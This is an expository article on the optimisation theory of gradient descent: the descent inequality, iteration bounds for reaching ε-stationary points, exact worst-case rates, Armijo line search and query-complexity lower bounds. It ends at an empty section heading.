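# Polynomial-Time Convergence of Gradient Descent to Approximate Stationary Points in Overparameterised Learning

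## Gradient descent, the Hessian and approximate stationary points

Gradient descent is an iterative method for finding low values of a differentiable function. At each step it computes the direction in which the function rises fastest and moves a short way in the opposite direction. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed the method in 1847, and variants of it now train most neural networks by reducing their error on the training data. This error function is nonconvex, which means it can have many valleys, ridges and passes instead of the single bowl shape of a convex function. No general theorem guarantees that gradient descent finds the lowest point of such a function. Under certain conditions, however, it provably reaches a point where the function is almost flat, and the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy wanted.

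### The training loss and its derivatives

A neural network is a function f(w; x) that turns an input x into a prediction. The vector w holds all its adjustable numbers, the weights. Take N training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a measure ℓ of how far a prediction lies from the correct answer. The empirical risk, or training loss, is the average

F(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w; xᵢ), yᵢ).

For regression, ℓ is usually the squared difference. The data stay fixed during training, so F depends on the weights alone. F does not measure how well the network predicts on inputs outside the training data.

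The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of F, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − η∇F(w), where the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) describes how backpropagation computes the gradient for a single example with one forward pass and one backward pass through the layers. A full gradient therefore requires one pair of passes for each of the N examples.

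The Hessian ∇²F(w) is the square matrix of second derivatives, and it describes curvature. Its eigenvalues are real numbers, each giving the curvature along one direction: where the eigenvalue is positive the loss curves upwards, and where it is negative the loss curves downwards. The spectral norm of the Hessian is the largest absolute value among these eigenvalues. A two-variable function that Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, use as a warm-up makes a convenient example. For F(w₁, w₂) = w₁² − w₂² the gradient is (2w₁, −2w₂) and the Hessian is the same everywhere:

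| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | −2 |

The eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the spectral norm is 2. Near the origin, the surface rises along the first axis and falls along the second, like a mountain pass.

The Hessian's spectral norm limits how fast the gradient can change. If the norm is at most β everywhere, moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr, as Pilanci explains in *Gradient descent on nonconvex smooth functions*. The number β is a smoothness constant. The larger it is, the shorter the distance over which one can rely on the gradient computed at a point. In the example, each update multiplies w₁ by 1 − 2η, so a step size of 1/4 halves w₁ every time. With a step size above 1, the update overshoots zero and leaves w₁ farther from zero than before, even though the loss curves gently upwards in that direction.

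### Why the theory settles for a small gradient

Finding the lowest value of a general nonconvex function F is intractable in the worst case. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) gives a short proof. It considers functions on an n-dimensional cube of side 1 whose value changes by at most L times the distance moved, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. An algorithm may evaluate the function at any points, and every evaluation returns zero. If the cube is divided into kⁿ smaller cubes of side 1/k, fewer than kⁿ evaluations leave at least one small cube without a test point. The function could fall to −L/(2k) at the centre of that cube and still be zero at every test point. Getting within ε of the minimum therefore takes at least (L/(2ε))ⁿ evaluations in the worst case, which is 10²⁰ for L = 2, ε = 0.01 and only ten variables.

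The number of queries still grows exponentially in n even when an algorithm can use gradients and higher derivatives. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a classical lower bound that grows as (1/ε)^(n/p) for functions whose first p derivatives all vary at a limited rate.

Those bounds assume that the algorithm can only probe the function at chosen points. Giving it the formula does not help in general either. Nesterov takes the problem of dividing n stones, with whole-number weights a₁, …, aₙ, into two piles of equal weight. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. He then writes down the polynomial

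Σxᵢ⁴ − (1/n)(Σxᵢ²)² + (Σaᵢxᵢ)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴.

The first two terms together are never negative, and their sum is zero only when all the xᵢ have the same absolute value. The last term is zero only when x₁ = 1, so if it is zero too, every xᵢ is either 1 or −1. The remaining term is then zero only if the stones marked 1 weigh as much as the stones marked −1. So the minimum is zero exactly when a fair division exists, and any method for minimising degree-four polynomials could solve the stones problem.

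Network losses belong to the hard class too. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, showed that finding weights with total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their construction used a specially wired network, but Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved the same for ordinary two-layer networks with just two inputs and two outputs. These are worst cases, and they do not include very wide networks. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit the data exactly, unless two examples give different answers for the same input. Good weights therefore exist for such networks,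 but this does not show that gradient descent finds them.

Theory therefore aims lower. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, and an ε-stationary point is one where its Euclidean norm is at most ε:

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ε.

A stationary point can be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. It is a local minimum if the Hessian's eigenvalues there are all positive, a local maximum if they are all negative, and a saddle if there are some of each. When some eigenvalues are zero, the Hessian may not determine the type. One function can have all three types, as in Pilanci's example F(w) = ¼Σ(wᵢ² − 1)², whose stationary points are all the vectors with entries −1, 0 or 1. In ten dimensions there are 59,049 of them, of which 1,024 are minima, one (the origin) is a local maximum, and the other 58,024 are saddles.

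An algorithm that stops at the first ε-stationary point may well stop near a saddle. In the earlier example, w₁² − w₂², gradient descent started at (1, 0.001) with step size 1/4 halves w₁ and multiplies w₂ by 3/2 at each step. After six steps the weights are near (0.016, 0.011) and the gradient norm is about 0.039, so the algorithm stops if ε = 0.05. If it continued, it would move away from the saddle and leave the square of side 2 centred there at the eighteenth step. A small gradient bounds how far the loss is above its minimum only under a further condition, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

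The tolerance ε matters because a function may have no exact stationary point, and it can be hard to tell whether it has one. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, proved that deciding this is NP-hard for polynomials of degree three. Deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is already NP-hard at degree four. The first result does not directly apply to training losses, because a cubic has no lower bound and a training loss is never negative. A differentiable function with a lower bound always has ε-stationary points, even when it has no exact one. For example, e^(−w) has no stationary point, but the magnitude of its slope is at most ε for every w beyond ln(1/ε).

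### Polynomial time and convergence in the limit

"Polynomial time" here means that the number of iterations is at most some polynomial in 1/ε and the dimension of the problem, and that each iteration takes one pass over the data. Carmon and colleagues quote the standard result that gradient descent needs at most 2βΔ/ε² iterations to find an ε-stationary point, where the initial gap Δ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. With β = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200,000 iterations. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the bound by a hundred.

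The number of weights does not appear in this formula, so optimisation researchers call the bound dimension-free. But in a neural network, both β and Δ may depend on the width, the depth and the input dimension. If β is exponential in any of these, so is the bound. A polynomial-time theorem for a particular network therefore has to include a proof that β is polynomial.

The meaning of "polynomial-time" also varies between fields. Nesterov calls a complexity bound that is polynomial in 1/ε "sublinear" and keeps "polynomial-time" for bounds that grow with ln(1/ε), that is, with the number of correct digits. Gradient descent does not meet this stricter standard. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, proved that in two or more dimensions no algorithm can find ε-stationary points in time polynomial in log(1/ε),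 unless every problem in the class PLS (roughly, problems of finding a local optimum by repeated improvement) has an efficient algorithm.

Many convergence theorems give no bound on the number of steps required. One in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers functions whose saddles all have a direction of strictly negative curvature. From a random start, and with a small enough constant step size, gradient descent on such a function either converges to a local minimum or decreases the loss without bound, with probability one. Convergence to a local minimum is a stronger result than reaching an ε-stationary point, but the theorem describes only the limit of infinitely many steps.

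Gradient descent can reach an approximate stationary point long before it gets near a local minimum. Du and colleagues built a function of n variables, with β and the range of the loss both polynomial in n, on which gradient descent passes near n saddles in turn. Each saddle takes a constant factor longer to escape than the one before. From a random start in a cube, the weights stay at least a fixed distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in n. The 2βΔ/ε² bound still holds on this function, so gradient descent reaches an ε-stationary point early, but that point is not near a minimum. Adding a little random noise whenever the gradient becomes small reduces the time to reach a minimum to a polynomial, so the delay is due to plain gradient descent and not to the function.

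### Overparameterisation

Fitting N examples exactly with a network that has q outputs and n weights means solving qN equations in n unknowns. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines a problem as overparameterised if n > qN and overdetermined if n < qN. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, one output and no bias terms has 101,000 weights, so with 50,000 training examples the problem is overparameterised. For almost every data set of that size, the weights that fit it exactly, if any exist, form a 51,000-dimensional surface.

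Extra weights do not help a network whose form prevents it from fitting the data. For example, a network whose output is a sum of squares cannot fit a negative label at any width. For more flexible networks, comparing the number of parameters with the number of data points is a fair guide to whether they can fit the data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that two-layer networks can fit any finite sample once parameters outnumber data points, and found that standard image classifiers easily fit randomly assigned labels.

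Some authors use "overparameterised" in a second sense, for a network with more weights than it needs to represent the function behind the data. Such a network can still have fewer weights than training examples. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, study a network with d inputs and m hidden neurons whose output is the sum of the squared neuron inputs. They call it sufficiently overparameterised when m exceeds a constant times d². But their theorem on finding a good starting point is informative only when the number of examples, N, is much larger than d³m, and the network has only dm weights.

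The 2βΔ/ε² bound needs neither kind of overparameterisation. Spare weights matter for other parts of the argument because they can make a training loss of zero attainable. Mu and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* that, in extremely wide networks, spare weights can also keep the weights close to their initial values.

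### The three ingredients of the guarantee

That last effect is useful because the loss of a multilayer network generally has no single β that holds for all weights. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers, trained to output 1 on the input 1, has the loss F(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its second derivative with respect to w₁ is 2w₂², which is unbounded. But on any closed and bounded set of weights, the Hessian of a twice continuously differentiable loss has bounded norm.

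The guarantee requires a small step size, bounded weights and a falling loss. The step size must be small relative to β, so β must be finite on the region the weights occupy. A falling loss can keep the weights in such a region, because if the loss never rises, they never leave the starting sublevel set, the set of all weights whose loss is no higher than the initial one. The loss falls because the step is small relative to β, and the descent inequality ties the size of the fall to the squared gradient. Since the loss cannot fall forever, the gradient must at some point be small. Gamarnik and colleagues use this argument for their quadratic network. They take β to be the largest Hessian spectral norm on the starting sublevel set, show that with high probability it is polynomial in d when the starting loss is low enough, and conclude that any fixed step size below 1/(2β) yields an ε-stationary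 point in time polynomial in 1/ε and d. Of the three conditions, bounded weights most often need a separate proof. In the toy network, every point on the unbounded curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss, so a falling loss alone does not confine the weights.

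## How a small enough step guarantees a decrease and an iteration count

Suppose the Hessian's spectral norm is at most β everywhere gradient descent goes, which must be proved separately for a neural network. A short calculation then gives a minimum amount by which each small enough step lowers the loss. Summing these amounts bounds the number of steps before the gradient becomes small.

### The descent inequality

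Taylor's theorem splits the change in the loss between w and w + v into a linear part and a curved part:

F(w + v) = F(w) + ∇F(w)·v + ½ vᵀ∇²F(z)v.

Here z is some point on the straight line between w and w + v. No eigenvalue of the Hessian at z exceeds β, so the curved part is at most ½β‖v‖². In gradient descent v = −η∇F(w), which makes the linear part −η‖∇F(w)‖² and the curved part at most ½βη²‖∇F(w)‖². The result is the descent inequality:

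F(w − η∇F(w)) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇F(w)‖².

If η is below 2/β and the gradient is not zero, the loss falls. The guaranteed decrease, η(1 − βη/2)‖∇F(w)‖², is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2β).

Sutherland (2024), in *Optimization*, proves the same inequality without second derivatives, assuming only that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Sutherland also points out that β only has to bound the curvature along the path from one iterate to the next, but it must do so along the whole path, because the loss may bend more sharply between the two ends than at them. The extreme case is F(w) = |w|, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at w = 0, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. A step of size 1 from w = 0.1 lands at −0.9 and raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.9.

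### Why the threshold is 2/β

The function F(w) = ½βw² of a single weight has slope βw and the same curvature β everywhere. Gradient descent on it multiplies w by 1 − ηβ at every step. For β = 100 and a start at w = 1, the first three iterates are:

| Step size η | Multiplier 1 − ηβ | Iterates | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | shrinks |
| 0.01 = 1/β | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | reaches the minimum at once |
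| 0.015 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | changes sign and shrinks |
| 0.02 = 2/β | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | oscillates for ever |
| 0.025 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | diverges |

For f(x) = βx²/2, each gradient step of size η multiplies the loss by (1 − ηβ)², and expanding the square shows that the descent inequality holds with equality. So β alone cannot guarantee a decrease when the step size is 2/β or larger. Such steps may still lower the loss on other functions, and neural networks often train with them.

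Only upward curvature limits the step size. On the loss −½βw², which curves downward, gradient descent multiplies w by 1 + ηβ at each step, and every positive step size η lowers the loss by more than the inequality requires.

### Adding up the decreases

Call the iterates w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. With η = 1/β, the descent inequality rearranges to

‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2β(F(wₜ) − F(wₜ₊₁)).

Add this up for t = 0 to T − 1. Every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

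Σ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2β(F(w₀) − F(w_T)) ≤ 2βΔ.

The second inequality holds because F(w_T) cannot be below the lowest possible loss. If all T gradients have norm above ε, the sum on the left is more than Tε², so T is less than 2βΔ/ε². Gradient descent therefore finds an ε-stationary point within 2βΔ/ε² iterations.

*Global rates of convergence for nonconvex optimization on manifolds* (2016) extends this argument to curved spaces such as spheres, with Euclidean space as a special case, and gives the same iteration count. For ε not too large, its general theorem assumes only that each step, however the algorithm picks it, lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm.

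Suppose β = 100, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and the step size is 1/β = 0.01. As long as the gradient norm is above 0.01, each step lowers the loss by at least 0.01²/200 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The loss can fall by at most Δ = 1 in total, so at most two million such steps are possible.

The two million is also the square of the factor by which the gradient norm may have to shrink. A single step of size 1/β cannot take the loss below its minimum, so ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2β(F(w) − min F) at every point. The gradient norm at the start is therefore at most √(2βΔ), about 14.1 in this example. Reaching 0.01 means shrinking it by a factor of up to 1,414, whose square is about two million.

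### The best iterate and the last one

The bound applies to the smallest gradient norm found so far, which may not be the most recent one. *Tight convergence rates of the gradient method on smooth hypoconvex functions* (Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos, 2022) explains that on a convex function the gradient norm falls at each iteration for any step size below 2/β. On a nonconvex function the norm can rise while the loss falls, so the theorems refer to its minimum over all iterates.

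With a single weight, Pilanci's example becomes the double well F(w) = ¼(w² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Between the two minima the second derivative never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so 1/2 is a safe step size. At w = 0.01 the gradient norm is just under 0.01. Gradient descent from there lowers the loss at every step, but the gradient norm rises to about 0.38 by the tenth step before shrinking as w approaches 1. The starting gradient norm remains the smallest so far until w is very close to 1.

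Because the sum of squared gradient norms is bounded, fewer than 2βΔ/ε² iterates can have a gradient norm above ε, however long gradient descent runs with η = 1/β. In the two-million-step example, a run of four million steps has a gradient norm of at most ε at more than half its iterates, so an iterate picked at random from the run is more likely than not to be ε-stationary. Pilanci also concludes that the gradient norm tends to zero, since an infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms tend to zero. But this doesn't tell us after how many steps the gradient norm stays below ε. In practice, gradient descent computes the gradient at every step, so it can stop at the first one that is small enough.

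### Smaller steps

For any step size below 2/β, the same summation gives at most

Δ / (η(1 − βη/2)ε²)

iterations. If η is at most 1/(2β), which is the range in the theorem of Gamarnik and colleagues, the bracket is at least 3/4 and the count is at most 4Δ/(3ηε²). At η = 1/(2β) this equals 8βΔ/(3ε²), or 2.67 million steps in the example. With still smaller steps the count approaches Δ/(ηε²). Then β drops out of the formula and matters only because it limits how large η may be.

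Overestimating β is therefore safer than underestimating it. If η is set to one over the guess, a guess ten times too high raises the number of steps needed from two million to about 10.5 million. A guess below half the true value makes η larger than 2/β, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Where the dimension enters

The derivation does not depend on the number of weights, because each of its steps uses the loss only along a single straight line. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*, count this among the main reasons for using gradient methods on large problems. The iteration count can still depend on the number of weights through β or Δ.

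It enters through Δ if the loss is a sum of n double wells, one for each weight. The Hessian is then diagonal, so β is still 2 between the minima, whatever n is. But from a start near the origin Δ is about n/4, and the bound becomes n/ε². In F(w) = ½(w₁ + … + wₙ − 1)² the dimension enters through β instead. Every entry of the Hessian is 1, so its largest eigenvalue is n. From a start at zero Δ is 1/2, and the bound is again n/ε². (Gradient descent with step size 1/n actually minimises this function in one step. The bound covers the worst function with a given β and Δ, and a particular function may be much easier.)

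Some of this growth comes from measuring the gradient with the Euclidean norm, which combines all n partial derivatives, so a fixed ε is stricter when n is larger. If ε is instead √n times a fixed number δ, so that the typical partial derivative has size δ, the bound for the n double wells is 1/δ² for every n. This is expected, since the wells do not interact and gradient descent works on all of them at once.

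Whether the bound is polynomial therefore depends on how fast β and Δ grow with the dimension n. For Δ = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 2 × 10⁶/ε² if β = n³ and about 2.5 × 10³⁰/ε² if β = 2ⁿ.

### The exact worst case

The summation argument overstates the number of steps because it uses the smallest possible decrease, ‖∇F‖²/(2β) at η = 1/β, for every step. The loss falls that little only if the surface curves upwards at the full rate β for almost the whole step, which brings the slope close to zero by the end. To keep the gradient large, the function would then have to bend downwards more sharply than a Hessian with spectral norm β allows.

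Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2021), in *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method*, proved that after T steps of size 1/β the smallest squared gradient norm is at most

4βΔ/(3T + 2),

and that some function attains this value for every T. The textbook bound is 2βΔ/(T + 1). In the example, the exact count is 1,333,333 steps, and there is a function on which one step fewer is not enough.

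The worst-case function has a single variable and the same slope U at every iterate. Each step has length U/β. The slope falls at rate β from U to U/2 over the first half of the step, then climbs back to U over the second half. The average slope is 3U/4, so each step lowers the loss by 3U²/(4β). After the last iterate, the function curves upwards to its minimum, which lowers the loss by a further U²/(2β). The total decrease after T steps and this final stretch is Δ, so 3TU²/(4β) + U²/(2β) = Δ, which gives U² = 4βΔ/(3T + 2).

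Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues found this bound by performance estimation, a method that Drori and Teboulle introduced for treating the search for the worst case as an optimisation problem. The problem is to choose a function and a starting point that make the smallest gradient as large as possible. Gradient descent visits only T + 1 points, so it is enough to choose the positions, losses and gradients at those points, subject to inequalities that hold exactly when some function with smoothness constant β fits them. The resulting problem can be solved numerically for particular values of T and η. The researchers guessed the general formula from such solutions and then checked it by algebra, so the final proof does not rest on the numerical work.

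Their formula is exact for steps up to 1/β and a valid bound for steps up to √3/β. Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos (2024), in *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent*, completed the picture with exact rates for every constant step size below 2/β. For β = 100, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01 the two ways of counting give these numbers of steps, in millions:

| Step size η | Summation argument | Exact worst case |
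|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.005 | 2.67 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 = 1/β | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.01155 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| 0.015 | 2.67 | 1.52 |
| 0.019 | 10.5 | 5.40 |

The best constant step is √(4/3)/β, about 15% longer than the usual 1/β, and it saves less than 3% of the iterations.

A separate limit on downward curvature helps more. At step size 1/β, the exact count in the example is 1.33 million if the Hessian's eigenvalues may be as low as −β, and one million if none is negative. If nothing limits the downward curvature, the count returns to two million. For an almost convex function, with no eigenvalue below −β/1000, the best constant step from the results of Rotaru and colleagues is about 1.94/β, which reduces the count to roughly 530,000. But they acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the lower limit on curvature can be especially difficult to estimate. They also designed a schedule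 of gradually increasing steps, which improves on the best constant step by about 1% or less in their numerical comparisons. All these refinements change the constant in front of βΔ/ε² but not the power of ε.

### Finding a step size without knowing β

For most networks nobody has a good value of β to put into these formulas. Backtracking line search gets round this by testing whether a step has lowered the loss enough. It starts from a generous step size η_max and checks the Armijo condition, named after the mathematician Larry Armijo:

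F(w − η∇F(w)) ≤ F(w) − cη‖∇F(w)‖²,

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the condition fails, the algorithm multiplies η by a shrink factor ρ, also between 0 and 1, and tries again.

The descent inequality ensures that this loop ends. Once η is at most 2(1 − c)/β, the factor 1 − βη/2 is at least c and the condition must hold. So the accepted step is either η_max itself or at least 2ρ(1 − c)/β, as Vaswani and Babanezhad (2025), in *Armijo Line-search Can Make (Stochastic) Gradient Descent Provably Faster*, recall from the standard theory. Each accepted step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇F(w)‖², so the summation argument applies again. If η_max is large, the count is at most

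βΔ / (2cρ(1 − c)ε²).

With c = ρ = 1/2, this is 4βΔ/ε², twice the count for someone who knows β. The values that Vaswani and Babanezhad give as typical, c = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.9, raise the bound in the example to about 5.6 billion steps, because with such a small c the test can accept steps close to 2/β, where the guaranteed decrease is almost zero. People still choose a small c because it allows longer steps, which usually work well in practice.

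The extra computation comes from evaluating the loss, since each trial needs one forward pass over the data but no new gradient. On the quadratic ½βw² with β = 100, η_max = 1 and c = ρ = 1/2, the condition holds only for steps up to 0.01. The search tries 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and accepts the eighth value, 1/128. The number of trials grows with the logarithm of βη_max, so a starting value that is a thousand times too large adds about ten trials per iteration. Starting each search near the last accepted step and allowing η to grow as well as shrink can avoid most of these trials.

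In *Adaptive Backtracking Line Search*, Cavalcanti, Lessard and Wilson (2024) counted the evaluations that backtracking uses on logistic regression, a convex problem. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, gradient descent with a fixed shrink factor of ρ = 0.2 used about 148,000 loss evaluations and 42,000 gradients, or 3.6 loss evaluations per gradient. They then replaced the fixed factor with one that shrinks the step more when the trial misses the required decrease by more. This reduced the totals to about 53,000 loss evaluations and 22,000 gradients and cut the running time by 56%. They also proved that the adaptive method has the same guarantees as ordinary backtracking on smooth nonconvex losses.

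Line search can also save more computation than it adds, because it adapts to the curvature near the current weights, whereas a single β must bound the curvature across the whole region. *Glocal Smoothness* (Fox, Mishkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of logistic regression once the model assigns every training example a probability above 0.99 for one of the two classes. The curvature there is about 25 times smaller than the global bound, so steps 25 times longer still lower the loss. For data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, Vaswani and Babanezhad proved that the accepted steps keep growing as the loss falls. The number of iterations needed to bring the loss within δ of its minimum then grows like ln(1/δ), compared with 1/δ for a fixed step of 1/β.

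For deep networks trained on the full data set, however, line search did worse than a constant step size in the experiments of *Stepping on the Edge* (2024). With a constant step the sharpness eventually levelled off, but with line search it kept rising and the accepted steps kept shrinking. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) reports the same pattern for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Every accepted step still lowers the loss, as the Armijo condition requires, but the decrease that the inequality can guarantee, at best ‖∇F‖²/(2β), gets smaller as the curvature along the path grows.

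## Whether any method can do better than the inverse-square count

The count of 2βΔ/ε² is an upper limit for gradient descent only. The function that gives the exact worst case is slow for gradient descent with one particular step size, and a different algorithm might find an approximate stationary point of it quickly. In high dimension, however, no algorithm improves on the order βΔ/ε² unless the loss has some useful property besides a smoothness constant β and an initial gap Δ. Faster methods exist in one or two dimensions.

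### Counting queries

Proofs of such limits use a model that Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed. The algorithm is given β, Δ and ε but no formula for F. It picks a point, receives the gradient there (in some versions also the value or higher derivatives), and uses all the results so far to pick the next point. The model counts only these queries, not the computation between them, so a lower bound also applies to methods that compute a lot to choose each point. A lower bound of T queries means that for every algorithm there is a function, with the given β and Δ, on which the algorithm needs at least T queries.

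It is enough to study the case β = Δ = 1. Chewi, Bubeck and Salim (2022) point out in *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions* that replacing F(w) by F(w√(Δ/β))/Δ makes both constants 1 and divides every gradient by √(βΔ). A bound of 1/ε² for the rescaled problem therefore becomes a bound of βΔ/ε² for the original.

### A chain that reveals one coordinate per query

In the first of their two papers on lower bounds, Carmon and colleagues proved that some functions require at least cβΔ/ε² queries, where c is a numerical constant. The bound holds even if the algorithm is randomised and receives the value and all derivatives at every query. Gradient descent is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible method for this class of functions.

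Their construction develops an idea of Nesterov's, the quadratic

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁)².

At the origin, only the partial derivative for w₁ is nonzero. Moving w₁ makes the derivative for w₂ nonzero, moving w₂ does the same for w₃, and so on. Suppose an algorithm starts at zero and changes a coordinate only after some derivative involving it has been nonzero, as gradient descent, momentum methods and Newton's method do. If the algorithm uses only gradients, it needs T queries before it can move w_T.

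This quadratic is too easy for the purpose, because it is convex and its Hessian shows the whole chain at once. Carmon and colleagues replaced each link by

Ψ(−wᵢ₋₁)Φ(−wᵢ) − Ψ(wᵢ₋₁)Φ(wᵢ),

where Ψ is zero up to 1/2 and then rises smoothly, and Φ is an S-shaped curve. While wᵢ₋₁ and wᵢ both lie strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, the function does not depend on wᵢ at all, so no derivative of any order gives information about it. The gradient norm is above 1 as long as any coordinate of the chain is below 1 in absolute value. An algorithm must therefore complete the whole chain before it can reach a small gradient.

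Scaling the function determines how long the chain can be. With T links, the function starts at most 12T above its lowest value, and its smoothness constant is at most ℓ, a number independent of T. Stretching the weights by a factor σ and multiplying the function by βσ²/ℓ gives a smoothness constant of at most β and a gradient norm above βσ/ℓ. Choosing σ = ℓε/β makes this lower bound on the gradient norm equal to ε. Each link then accounts for at most 12ℓε²/β of loss, so an initial gap of Δ allows about βΔ/(12ℓε²) links. The descent inequality guarantees a decrease of ε²/(2β) per step, which is also proportional to ε²/β, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant.

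An algorithm might still make faster progress by moving coordinates it has no information about. To prevent this, Carmon and colleagues rotate the chain inside a larger space. For a deterministic algorithm, whose queries are predictable, they choose each new axis at right angles to every earlier query, which takes 2T + 1 dimensions. For a randomised algorithm, they rotate the chain at random beforehand. A random axis in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any given point, and the flat stretch between −1/2 and 1/2 absorbs the small overlap. This requires on the order of T² log T dimensions.

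For fixed β and Δ, the required dimension grows like 1/ε² for the deterministic construction and, up to logarithms, like 1/ε⁴ for the randomised one. The network with 101,000 weights described earlier has enough dimensions for a deterministic chain of about 50,000 links. With the constants in the proof, the randomised construction needs almost a trillion dimensions for a chain of 175 links. Carmon and colleagues did not know whether that many are necessary.

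Parallel computing does not help either. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) proves that in high dimension an algorithm still needs on the order of 1/ε² successive rounds, even if it can make polynomially many queries at once in each round.

### The resisting oracle in one dimension

The chain construction needs many dimensions, and faster algorithms exist in low dimension. Carmon and colleagues cite a grid search by Stephen Vavasis that, for a fixed number n of variables, takes on the order of ε^(−2n/(n+2)) queries, or 1/ε in two dimensions. As n grows, the exponent approaches 2, and the method also needs about 2ⁿ queries, so its advantage disappears once n is much above log(1/ε).

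Even for functions of one variable, where a hard example cannot rely on dimensions the algorithm has not explored, Chewi and colleagues found a lower bound of order 1/ε² for deterministic algorithms that use only gradients. Their argument sets β = Δ = 1 and F(0) = 1, so F can never fall below zero. A point counts as ε-stationary if the absolute value of the slope there is strictly less than ε. The argument uses a "resisting oracle", which gives the least helpful answer to every query.

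1. Answer every query with the slope −ε. Because the algorithm is deterministic and the answers never vary, all its query points follow in advance. It remains to find a permitted function with slope −ε at every one of them.
2. A straight line of slope −ε falls from 1 to 0 between w = 0 and w = 1/ε. To stay above zero after that, the function has to rise somewhere, and it can do so between the queries.
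3. In a gap of length s, let the slope increase at rate 1 for half the gap and decrease at rate 1 for the other half. It starts and ends at −ε, and its average is s/4 − ε. The function therefore changes by s(s/4 − ε), which is positive if s is above 4ε and at least s²/8 if s is at least 8ε.
4. Suppose the queries divide the interval from 0 to 1/ε into fewer than 1/(32ε²) gaps. The gaps shorter than 8ε cover less than 1/(4ε) in total. Leave the function straight there, which costs less than 1/4 in height. The longer gaps cover more than 3/(4ε). Since k numbers with sum S have squares that add up to at least S²/k, the function rises by more than 2 across these gaps.
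5. The function therefore ends the interval higher than it began. Repeating the same pattern for ever keeps it above zero, and a query beyond 1/ε counts as one at the matching point of the first interval.

An algorithm that makes so few queries receives only slopes of −ε, so it cannot have found an ε-stationary point. For example, with ε = 0.01 the interval runs from 0 to 100, and 2,000 evenly spaced queries leave gaps of 0.05. The function can rise by 0.05 × (0.0125 − 0.01) = 0.000125 in each gap, and so by 0.25 over the whole interval, while sloping downwards at every query point.

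This argument fails for a randomised algorithm, because the function must be fixed before the algorithm draws its random numbers. Chewi and colleagues sample points uniformly between 0 and 2/ε. If the slope were −ε or steeper almost everywhere on that interval, the function would fall by about 2, which is not allowed. So the slope must be positive or smaller than ε in size on a set whose total length is at least a fixed constant. A random point lands in this set with probability of order ε, so about 1/ε draws are enough to find one. If the slope at that point is positive, an ε-stationary point lies between it and zero, and repeated halving finds it in about log(1/ε) more queries. No randomised method that uses only gradients can improve on 1/ε, since the only upturn may lie in any of 1/ε intervals of length 1.

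Function values make the search much easier. The value at the midpoint shows on which side the upturn lies, so an algorithm can halve the interval from the beginning. The orders below are all exact up to constant factors:

| Answer to each query | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Value and gradient | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |

*On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of p-th Order Hölder Smooth* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) extends this table to smoother functions. If the second derivative also changes at a limited rate, the deterministic gradient-only count falls to ε^(−3/2), while the other three entries stay the same. Querying higher derivatives does not help in one dimension, because the function can be exactly linear near every query.

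### From one dimension to many

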